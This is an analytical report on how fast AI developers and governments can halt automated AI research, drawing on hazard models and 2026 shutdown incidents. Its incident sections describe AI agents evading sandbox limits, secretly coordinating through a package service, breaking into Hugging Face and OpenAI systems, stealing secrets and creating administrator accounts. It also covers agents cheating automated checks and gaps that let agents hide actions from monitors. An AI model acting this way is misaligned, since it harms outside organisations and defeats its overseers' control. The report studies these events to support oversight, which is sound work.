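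A company is more likely to decide on a halt shortly before a new model starts doing research, because companies look hardest for danger when they test a new model and do much of that testing then. A delay that starts at that point has a more than one-in-ten chance of including the new model's first day as a researcher. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would help, because a shutdown that takes three days and begins early in the wait would finish before the new model started. In such a case, keeping the new model out of the research may do more good than stopping the old ones a day sooner.

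### How much research has sped up so far

The estimates of eightfold and fifteenfold acceleration apply to developers that have automated everything. Evidence about present-day research suggests much smaller gains, and much of it is people's impressions of their own work. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 estimated their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They add that research as a whole speeds up by less than the human tasks within it, because labour is only one input.

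Their estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has made AI research about 9% more productive is based on the fourfold figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold increase compounded over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster at all. If each point had added the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

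Anthropic's staff have since reported a twelvefold gain from the company's best internal model, but this doesn't settle whether the feedback has crossed the threshold. That model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, and if it is at least 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain works out at less than 15% a point. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

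Research can be fast even when feedback falls short of the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates speed from feedback mathematically: higher research productivity can speed up progress without changing whether improvements amplify each other, and amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times as fast as people could manage alone, which would produce a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

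Measures of a whole company's progress come closer to estimating a progress multiplier than staff surveys do. In a September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up. The disclosure that Anthropic had met its threshold for a doubling came two months later, as did METR's figure of 1.9.

The best score on Epoch's index, meanwhile, has climbed at a roughly steady rate since 2024. A public index cannot include models that a company keeps to itself, such as those behind Anthropic's acceleration, so the two trends conflict less than they seem to. AI may also have helped keep the rate steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Still, anyone who claims that the whole field is already moving several times as fast as in 2024 has to explain why the index hasn't climbed faster.

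*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has much larger multipliers. According to Interconnects, AI research in the scenario becomes 2, 4, 100 and finally 1,000 times as productive, counting the time that experiments take. Davidson and Houlden report that the forecast behind the scenario assigns a multiplier of 5 to AI systems that surpass human coders and 417 to systems that surpass human researchers. The forecast bases such figures on estimates of how abundant AI labour would affect the choice, size and quality of experiments, not on observed speedups.

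Much of the gap between 5 and 417 comes from assuming that the AI systems have the judgement of the very best researchers. There is no evidence yet on how much an entire workforce with such judgement would speed up research. A multiplier of 417 is also well above the theoretical limit, which Forethought puts at about 100 times the recent pace. At that limit, effective training compute (chips and better software combined) would double every day or so. The scenario's average pace is less extreme than its peak, though. Davidson and Houlden roughly convert its central forecast to ten years of recent progress in 13 months, an average multiplier of about nine. They put the chance of a faster explosion at around 20%.

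The only multiplier supported by measurements today is about 2, and it comes from one company, which redacted much of the evidence. A multiplier of 4 for a fully automated developer is an informed guess, and 30 is at the high end of the same guesswork. Figures in the hundreds come from a scenario. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

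This is enough to support the premise that the multiplier could become large, but it gives much less support to any particular deadline for a shutdown. With a limit of seven equivalent days, a developer would have 42 hours to stop if the multiplier were 4, and 5.6 hours if it were 30.

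## What is lost when research continues after the decision to stop

A deadline for stopping matters only if something bad happens after it. A board can use equivalent progress to measure how far its research has moved since the decision, but a later stop can undo only some of that progress.

Trained weights are fairly easy to deal with, because the developer can encrypt them, restrict access to the keys and run no copies. If no copy has left the company and the model hasn't done any work, the board is almost back where it was on Monday. Most unfinished experiments end when the chips stop. A training run that stops halfway leaves a saved version of the model that someone could continue training, but the developer can encrypt that too.

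Ideas are harder to get rid of. If an automated researcher finds a much cheaper training method on Tuesday and an engineer reads about it on Wednesday, the engineer will still know it when the halt ends. As automation proceeds, people may learn of fewer of these ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that start each round of research afresh, linked to earlier rounds only by a memory file, a shared forum and a leaderboard. A developer could wipe all three, but other agents might soon rediscover the ideas. When the agents worked on sycophancy (a model's tendency to go along with a user's false belief), 98% of their methods took the same basic approach, which built on published work. Other agents would probably find a similar method within days of a restart.

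A company's board can't undo what a system does outside the company during the delay. The system might publish code, move money or break into someone else's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. One such act in the first hour of the delay could do more damage than 90 days of research progress that stays inside the company. A developer that can't stop its research quickly may therefore avoid much of the harm by immediately cutting its systems' outside connections.

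### Crossing a dangerous level

Suppose that a system above some level of capability could escape its developer's control for good. The board doesn't know where that level is, and thinks research at the baseline pace is equally likely to reach it on any of the next 365 days. The chance of reaching it during a shutdown delay is then the progress made during the delay, measured in days at the baseline pace, divided by 365. For a three-day delay at the baseline pace, the chance is 3/365, or 0.8%. At 30 times that pace, the same delay allows 90 days of progress, so the chance is 90/365, or about 25%. Stopping in six hours at the faster pace would reduce it to 2%.

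The answer depends as much on the board's beliefs about the level as on the multiplier. For a three-day delay, the chances of crossing are:

| Where the board thinks the level lies | m = 1 | m = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the next 365 days of baseline progress | 0.8% | 25% |
| Anywhere in the next 120 days | 2.5% | 75% |
| Even chance that it is already behind, otherwise anywhere in the next 365 days | 0.4% | 12% |
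| More than 90 days ahead | 0% | 0% |
| Already behind | 0% | 0% |

A delay can do harm even where this table shows zero. If the level is 200 days of research ahead at the baseline pace, the systems don't reach it during the delay, but they complete 90 of those days. If people and records have kept the ideas, only 110 days remain when research resumes, which is less than four days' work at 30 times the baseline pace. If the systems have already passed the level, a faster stop can't prevent that, but it can shorten the time they have to use the ability. The calculation leaves out the danger of that use.

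An even spread over 365 days is also an odd assumption for this board if it decided to halt because of an alarming test result, since the level is then probably close or already passed. The even spread better suits a halt on general grounds, such as research exceeding an agreed speed. After a bad test result, the true chance of crossing the level could be 75%, or zero if research has already passed it, and the board may not know which.

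### Danger per step and danger per month

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of moving forward from the danger of standing still, using an economic model of a developer under a pacing rule. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to stronger systems whose properties nobody yet knows. It accrues with each unit of capability gained, however quickly the developer gains it. *State hazard* comes from having systems of a given capability in use, and it accrues with each month of use. The monthly rate at which people lose control of AI for good is

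[h(F) + k(F) · v] · e^(−S).

Here F is capability, v is the speed at which it rises, h is the state hazard per month, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both hazards.

A pause in capability research sets v to zero, but state hazard continues for as long as the existing models stay in use. Delaying the pause therefore adds mainly step hazard. At 30 times the baseline pace, the board's three days contain 90 days' worth of research steps but only three days of exposure to state hazard, and a prompt halt would have avoided only part of that exposure if customers kept their models. The delay can also raise state hazard afterwards if the developer uses the stronger models it has by Thursday instead of locking them away.

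Gan puts numbers on the model using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The scenario covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, it carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The total hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, and step hazard is half of it throughout. Three days of step hazard amount to a 0.02% chance of catastrophe at the starting rate and almost 6% at the final rate.

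That increase is roughly 250-fold. Faster research accounts for a factor of 28, and the remaining factor of nine arises because each unit of progress becomes more dangerous as systems get stronger. A delay budget fixed in equivalent days adjusts only for the faster research, so a limit that is safe for today's systems may be too generous for later ones.

These estimates rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured the hazards. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers put the median chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, the 6% risk from three more days of research would fall to about half a percent.

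Even then, not all of the step hazard is a loss caused by the delay, because the developer will take the same steps anyway if the halt later lifts. Taking them on Tuesday means taking them without whatever it would have learned about safety during the halt. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger of every later step by 64%, so before a year-long halt the extra steps would add about two-thirds of that 6% to the long-run hazard. They would add nothing if nobody learned anything during the halt, and the whole 6% if the halt were permanent.

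In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan calculates how much hazard is removed by each month of slower development. If a developer that uses half of its computing power for capability research raises that share by one percentage point, the scenario ends 0.11 months earlier and the cumulative hazard rises by about 0.009. Cumulative hazard is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period, and for small amounts it is close to a probability. Dividing the added hazard by the months saved gives about 0.083, so slowing down slightly would remove about 8.3% of hazard for each month of later arrival.

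The value of a month can also be negative. An extra month gives safety research more time to make later steps safer, but it also adds a month of exposure to models already in use. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only adds exposure and makes matters worse at any pace. Even when safety research is productive, Gan finds that the value of a month's pause turns negative about two months before the end of the scenario, because the existing models are very dangerous by then and few steps remain for new research to make safer.

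Taken at face value, this means a board that halted research in the last two months would do harm, and a slow shutdown would be an advantage. But the model assumes that the danger ends when the scenario does, and Gan finds that late delays can help if the danger continues. The pause in the model also leaves existing AI systems in use. A halt that takes automated researchers out of service would reduce exposure to them, but an order that only stops training would not.

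### Trusted systems, suspect systems and close rivals

Suppose the board trusts its systems completely and halts research only because governments and the public can't keep up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this problem by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Technology has sped up in this example, but people still think at the same speed and institutions keep to their old schedules.

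Kennedy had to make a decision because the missiles were already in Cuba. By contrast, ninety days of research progress that a developer keeps secured requires no decision from a president or a parliament, and the board can hold it for as long as the institutions need. The premise of irreversibility is therefore fairly weak for systems that everyone trusts. It is stronger if a dangerous result gets out. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

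The premise is strongest when the board suspects the automated researchers themselves. They help build their successors, and three days may be long enough to shape one. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best raised the model's score on an audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic eventually released. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

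The purpose was to make the successor safer, and the result doesn't show that a misaligned researcher could make a successor less safe as easily. But such a researcher might have the same access, and 60 hours would fit within the board's three days.

The board could discard everything the suspect systems had worked on since Monday. That would require complete records, and the previous week's work may be no safer. If the systems had been misaligned for a month before anyone noticed, three more days would lengthen the suspect period by only a tenth. Earlier detection would then help more than a faster shutdown, unless a system found out about the decision to halt and so had a reason to do at once what it might otherwise have put off.

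A close rival reduces the benefit of a quick stop. If the rival is 60 equivalent days behind and also works at 30 times the baseline pace, it is two calendar days behind. Stopping on Monday may keep the first developer below the dangerous level, but the rival could cross that level two days after the first developer would have.

The rivalry also gives the developer a reason to stop slowly, since when the halt lifts it will still have the ideas from those three days. Gan models three competing labs and asks how much hazard a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. A lab acting alone requires 8.3%, while a common rule designed to maximize the three labs' joint payoff requires only 0.25%. Competition for commercial leadership accounts for 7.5 points of the difference, and another half a point arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates.

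Scaled down to a three-day delay, the thresholds are about 0.8% for a single lab and 0.025% for the labs jointly. If a faster shutdown would remove half a percentage point of hazard, the labs would jointly gain from it, but the lab that had to shut down would prefer the delay. The size of this gap depends partly on an assumption, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research. But the incentive to stop slowly exists whenever a head start improves a company's chances.

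### Safety research that speeds up as well

If AI systems do research 30 times as fast, some of that research may be on making them safe. During the board's delay, they could then also do the equivalent of up to 90 days of safety research, which a complete halt would stop.

Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known alignment failures, including deception and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

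Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for each failure after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

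Three days would be plenty of time for this kind of work. The agents could work so fast because public tests for these failures already existed and scored attempts quickly. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after a system has been working for days, and that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. In that case, a delay would add less safety knowledge than the extra capability requires.

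Someone also has to judge whether the safety results are good enough to rely on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that AI researchers with no hidden aims could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is disastrously wrong. It points out that there is no agreed test for whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe, and that people's judgement on such questions is often systematically flawed. Training agents to win human approval shifts their mistakes towards those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents built from the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

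In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in alignment they might be discovered only after a misaligned system is in use.

Human review doesn't speed up when the research does. Suppose the developer's staff can check safety results as fast as research at the baseline pace produced them. By Thursday, they have checked three days' worth and have 87 days' worth left, which will take almost three months to check even if research has stopped completely. So the delay may produce a lot of safety research without giving the board much it can use on Thursday.

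AI reviewers could help reduce the backlog. Chen and colleagues used them to look for cheating in 1,601 attempts, far more than people could have checked by rerunning them. The reviewers confirmed cheating in 39 cases, eight of which involved attempts to mislead the automated check on proposals. This is encouraging, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chan and colleagues still consider using AI reliably for oversight an unsolved problem. AI advisers might also help governments, though *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the speed of human thought and of institutions would still limit good decisions.

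The objection is more persuasive as a case for letting safety research continue during a halt. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows more than four times as fast during a pause if the freed computing power goes to safety research than if it all goes to customers. To apply this exemption, someone would have to tell safety research from capability research, which Gan accepts is difficult. The board would also need researchers it can trust, and it could hardly leave its automated researchers in charge of the safety work if it had called the halt because it suspected them.

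## How long it took to stop AI systems in 2026

The board's three days have so far been an assumption. In 2026, the US government ordered a developer to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had to stop its own agents more than once. These events give some idea of how long it takes to stop AI systems in practice. None of them halted all of a company's research, but their dates show which steps took up the time.

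A response to danger can have six stages:

1. *Detection.* A person or an automated monitor notices a sign of danger.
2. *Confirmation.* People work out what the sign means and whether it is a false alarm.
3. *Decision.* Someone with the authority to stop the activity decides to do so.
4. *Drafting and delivery.* Someone writes the order and gets it to the people who must carry it out.
5. *Execution.* The developer shuts the systems down.
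6. *Proof.* Someone establishes that the activity has stopped.

The shutdown delay is the time it takes to deliver the order and carry it out. If the research really has stopped, proving it adds nothing to the response time, but without proof nobody knows whether it has stopped. When a company stops its own systems, a phone call may be enough to draft and deliver the order. A government has to find a legal power that fits and write an order the company can follow.

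### The Commerce Department's order

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required the company to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

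The Miami Herald says one of the models was unavailable "within hours". *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says Anthropic announced on 12 June that it had disabled access, which gives a more exact limit. If that means 12 June on the East Coast, execution took at most six hours and 39 minutes. If it means 12 June in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, the limit is nine hours and 39 minutes.

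The earlier stages are harder to date. The letter came a few days after Fable 5's release, so if the release prompted the government's concern, the stages from detection to the letter's delivery took only days. Officials may have started worrying before the release. Anthropic thought the order might have resulted from a misunderstanding about security flaws in Fable 5, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

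Anthropic described the letter as an "export controls directive" that cited national security authorities. The government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. As Anthropic described it, this order restricted access by nationality and did not require anyone to stop doing research, so an American engineer at Anthropic could apparently have kept using Mythos 5 to run experiments. The accounts of the shutdown describe customers losing access but do not establish whether the company stopped using the model for research.

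Anthropic's response was also much broader than the order. Cutting off every user was quicker than singling out foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality, which suggests that many of them could not have cut off only foreign nationals on a Friday evening. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, so American customers went without the models for more than two weeks, even though the order did not apply to them.

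### The intrusion at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. They had found a way around both restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates, with times in UTC:

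| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent uses the package service to leave a message for other agents |
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitor raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff open a security incident and take the package service offline |
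| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitor raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| By 23 July | Staff report that all work using the main model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
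| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version, which it had missed |

The last shutdown came 78 days after the first message. Detection took about 14 days, another 54 passed before anyone began permanently stopping the test runs, and the shutdowns took the last ten.

Confirmation was slow partly because what one team knew did not reach the people who could act on it. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the importance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders who handled the 5 July incident, although another team had seen some of this activity in late May. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

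The decision on 27 June, by contrast, was not slow. Staff investigated the alert, traced it to the right test, found that agents were using the package service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop. A switch that could end every run in a second would have made no difference, because nobody intended to stop the runs.

Staff acted quickly on 5 July, taking the package service offline that day and getting a rebuilt version running less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. But they treated the incident as a security breach and did not understand what the agents' cooperation meant. The agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuild.

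After the alert of 19 July, confirming the incident and deciding how to respond took a total of five hours and 34 minutes. During that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI store and took control of one of the machines running their test environment. A delay of a few hours can therefore matter a good deal even without a large progress multiplier.

These proportions depend on the starting date. Measured from 8 July, when the agents regained the internet access that led to the intrusion, the whole response took three weeks, and the shutdown took nearly half of that time. The May date seems better, because people at OpenAI had by then seen both kinds of behaviour that made the intrusion possible. If those early signs were too ambiguous to count, slow execution was a bigger part of the problem.

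The last ten days also show that it is hard to prove a model has stopped. The report of 23 July missed a version that was shut down on 29 July. That version had little traffic, so it probably did little work in the meantime, but it was a working copy from a model family that OpenAI was trying to lock away.

Most of these times come from OpenAI alone. METR (2026) and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their investigation therefore did not cover the decision of 27 June or any of the shutdown.

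Hugging Face was quicker to protect itself. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But this did not stop the agents, which spent the following days breaking into OpenAI's own network.

### An intrusion found weeks later

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August, between 44 and 74 days later, by which time there was presumably no activity left to stop. OpenAI told the Australian authorities in September and says it has found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

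There are probably other cases like this one. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Incidents found in old records have usually gone undetected for some time. Incidents that nobody has found yet have no recorded response time, so an average of the known cases will be too low.

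### The September incident and the wider pause

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run that had no permission to use the live internet found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

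Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* adds that the failure of the automatic stop led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. The two and a half hours therefore include both a technical failure and some human hesitation, in unknown proportions. That delay was almost 90% of a response that lasted at most about 168 minutes.

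OpenAI already had a rule for such cases, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it appears to have covered this run. Stopping the run took five times as long as the 30 minutes allowed for checking the alert.

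Detection had improved since the summer, at least for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI had extended its monitoring to many more activities, which required an estimated 20% more computing power for the model use it monitors. Automated monitors can get faster as AI systems do, but a reviewer who is unsure whether a run should have stopped cannot speed up in the same way. This is a reason to expect confirmation and decision to take up a growing share of response times.

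After stopping the run, OpenAI decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. It announced this by 25 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That would put the start on 20 September, the day OpenAI stopped the single run. But if the wider pause began only when it was announced, it lasted about six days, and the company's other top models may have kept working for five days after the incident.

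This pause was the closest OpenAI came to a halt in 2026. A model that cannot run code or use other tools cannot do much research, and The Tribune's quotation confirms that the pause covered internal use of frontier models as well as training. Less capable models could keep running. The published dates do not show how long it took from the decision to pause until the last process ended, which is the shutdown delay the board would most like to know.

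OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, readers of the September announcement could have believed the pause was still in force. The company says it used the pause to let teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming. It also says it improved its shutdown systems.

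On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a detection time of 15 minutes applies only to monitored actions. OpenAI says it has since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

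### The same intervals at a faster pace

The following hypothetical conversions show how much progress would occur in the same intervals if research ran at a constant 10 or 30 times the baseline pace.

| Interval | Length in 2026 | m = 10 | m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce order: delivery to loss of customer access | up to 6.7 hours | 2.8 days | 8.3 days |
| Hugging Face: first message to a team noticing | 14 days | 140 days | 420 days |
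| Hugging Face: noticing to the final stop beginning | 54 days | 540 days | 4.4 years |
| Hugging Face: start of that stop to last shutdown | 10 days | 100 days | 300 days |
| Medicare portal: access to discovery | 44–74 days | 440–740 days | 3.6–6.1 years |
| September: internet access to acknowledged alert | up to 18 minutes | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| September: acknowledged alert to manual stop | 2.5 hours | 25 hours | 3.1 days |
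| September: one run stopped to wider pause | up to 5 days | 50 days | 150 days |

The Commerce order affected customers, so its row applies to research only if a developer could stop research as quickly. The 300 days for the Hugging Face shutdown are an upper limit because most of the work had ended within four days. Simple multiplication is unreliable for entries as large as those given in years, though any correction for accelerating research would make them larger.

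At 30 times the baseline pace, a limit of seven equivalent days allows five hours and 36 minutes. On 19 July, OpenAI started the shutdown five hours and 34 minutes after the alert and took ten days to complete it. If the limit had applied to the whole response, a developer working at 30 times the baseline pace would have had two minutes left to complete the shutdown. The September response would have stayed within the limit, at about three and a half equivalent days.

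If OpenAI had been able to shut everything down instantly in July, the response would have taken 68 days instead of 78, still equivalent to more than five years of progress at the faster pace. If the team that noticed the messages in late May had got the runs stopped for good the next day, the response would have taken 25 days, even with a ten-day shutdown. Better communication inside the company would have saved five times as much time as an instant shutdown. In the Medicare case, an instant shutdown would have saved no time.

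The switch mattered far more in September. The response took 168 minutes, but would have taken 18 if the automatic stop had worked. The company had two different problems within about two months, and executing the shutdown faster would have helped substantially only with the second. A fast shutdown becomes more valuable as detection improves, because shutdown then accounts for a larger share of the response time.

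It would still be useful to the board, whose problem begins once it has made its decision. Each day saved from then on prevents the same amount of progress, however long the board took to notice the danger.

### Why cutting off customers says little about research

Anthropic's response to the Commerce Department was fast and visible outside the company, but a developer may not be able to halt research in an evening too. Customers reach a model through a few channels that the company controls, such as its website and its interface for programmers, where it can refuse every request for a named model. Research jobs start inside the company, where many teams run them on different groups of machines, often with unreleased versions of a model. Staff may lose track of some of these versions, as OpenAI did with the one it found on 29 July.

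Customers also have no control over the machines that run the model. OpenAI's agents had some control on 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a research cluster. Staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, along with other footholds. Stopping agents with that kind of access is a different task from refusing a customer's request, especially if the agents have a reason to keep working.

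Cutting off customers' access can speed up research, because the developer may use the freed chips for research unless the order forbids it. If half of a company's chips for running models had served customers, the company could double its number of automated researchers. In Davidson and Houlden's model, that would make software progress about 23% faster (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23).

Outsiders would also find a research halt much harder to check. When Anthropic disabled its models, visitors to its website could see that one was no longer available, but no public page shows which models a company's own researchers are using.

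There is some better evidence that a developer can stop internal work quickly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training on 20 July, the day after the alert (containers are the separate environments in which agents run code). OpenAI also says that immediately after the incident it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case in which the company paused its staff's limited access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed.

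OpenAI could stop many runs at once by removing something they all needed. Anthropic had done much the same in June when it cut off everyone instead of sorting customers by nationality. More selective work was slower. OpenAI had to find every version of one model family, and then check the paused workloads one at a time to see which could safely resume. Even the August pause in reinforcement learning "did not halt all research", according to OpenAI.

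A developer whose only quick way to halt research is to stop everything will also stop its safety research. If the board wants safety research to continue, the developer's staff will need to separate it from other research before the emergency.

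## Orders prepared in advance that take effect at once

A halt order can save time if its terms are settled in advance, if it binds the recipient on delivery, or if it takes effect automatically when a measurement crosses a set threshold. An order can have one of these properties without having all three, though the phrase "kill switch" tends to suggest them all. The Commerce Department's June letter, for example, bound Anthropic on delivery, but nothing suggests that officials had prepared it in advance. The three properties also shorten different stages of the response.

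| Property of the order | Stages it shortens | Stages it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized in advance | Decision, drafting | Detection, confirmation, execution |
| Effective on delivery | Execution, because the target can't wait for its challenge to end | Everything before delivery |
| Triggered automatically | Confirmation and decision, and also detection if someone already measures the trigger | Execution |

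None of these measures makes it easier to prove that research has stopped. If a developer takes a week to notice a danger, only an automatic trigger can shorten that delay. At 30 times the baseline pace, a week of research equals 210 days at the baseline pace.

### An inspector's power to clear a mine

A federal mine inspector in the United States can order people out of a mine without anyone else's approval. Under section 107(a) of the Mine Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, an inspector who finds an imminent danger determines how much of the mine it affects and orders the operator to withdraw people from that area, with some exceptions. The order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger no longer exists. The operator has 30 days to apply to a review commission, but neither the commission nor a court may grant temporary relief.

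Congress has already set in law who may issue the order, what the inspector must find first and what the operator must then do. In an emergency, the inspector only has to judge the danger and decide the boundary of the area the order covers. The inspector must describe both in the written order, but is describing something he or she has just seen.

Section 107 also has a much slower procedure for dangers that are not yet imminent. If a condition can't be fixed with existing technology and may lead to an imminent danger, the inspector issues a notice. The government then investigates, and holds a public hearing if an interested party asks for one, before it orders anyone out. That delay may be acceptable in a mine. But if AI research is moving at 30 times the baseline pace, a dangerous level of capability that is 90 baseline days away is three calendar days away. A law for AI research modeled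 on section 107 would have to allow immediate orders for some dangers that are not yet imminent, because they would otherwise arrive before the hearing ended.

The inspector can also act quickly because he or she is at the mine. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends placing auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the inspectors who work full-time at nuclear plants. These auditors would have privileged access to security information, but the paper doesn't propose letting them issue orders. An auditor with a mine inspector's powers would save the time it takes to persuade someone in Washington, but would need to understand what the automated researchers were doing.

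### Nuclear orders that bind during a challenge

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order binding immediately, even while a company challenges it, if public health, safety or interest requires it or if the violation was wilful. Ordinarily, a company can challenge an order before it takes effect. Under *Orders*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, it has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing, unless the order sets a different period. The agency's rules have provided for "immediately effective" orders since 1962, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015).

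The company can ask the official who presides over the case to lift the order's immediate effect, and generally gets an answer within 15 days. The official may not suspend the order while considering the request. If the official rules in the company's favour, the order stays in effect until the commission acts on the ruling.

Challenging the order therefore doesn't give the company more time. Under the ordinary procedure, an AI developer working at 30 times the baseline pace could do 600 days' worth of baseline research in the 20 days it had to demand a hearing.

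When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, its order took effect immediately, but that did not shorten the stages before the order. The commission's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987) recounts that a regional office learned on 24 March 1987 that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission issued the order a week later, on 31 March. By then it had established that the sleeping had gone on, at times, for at least five months.

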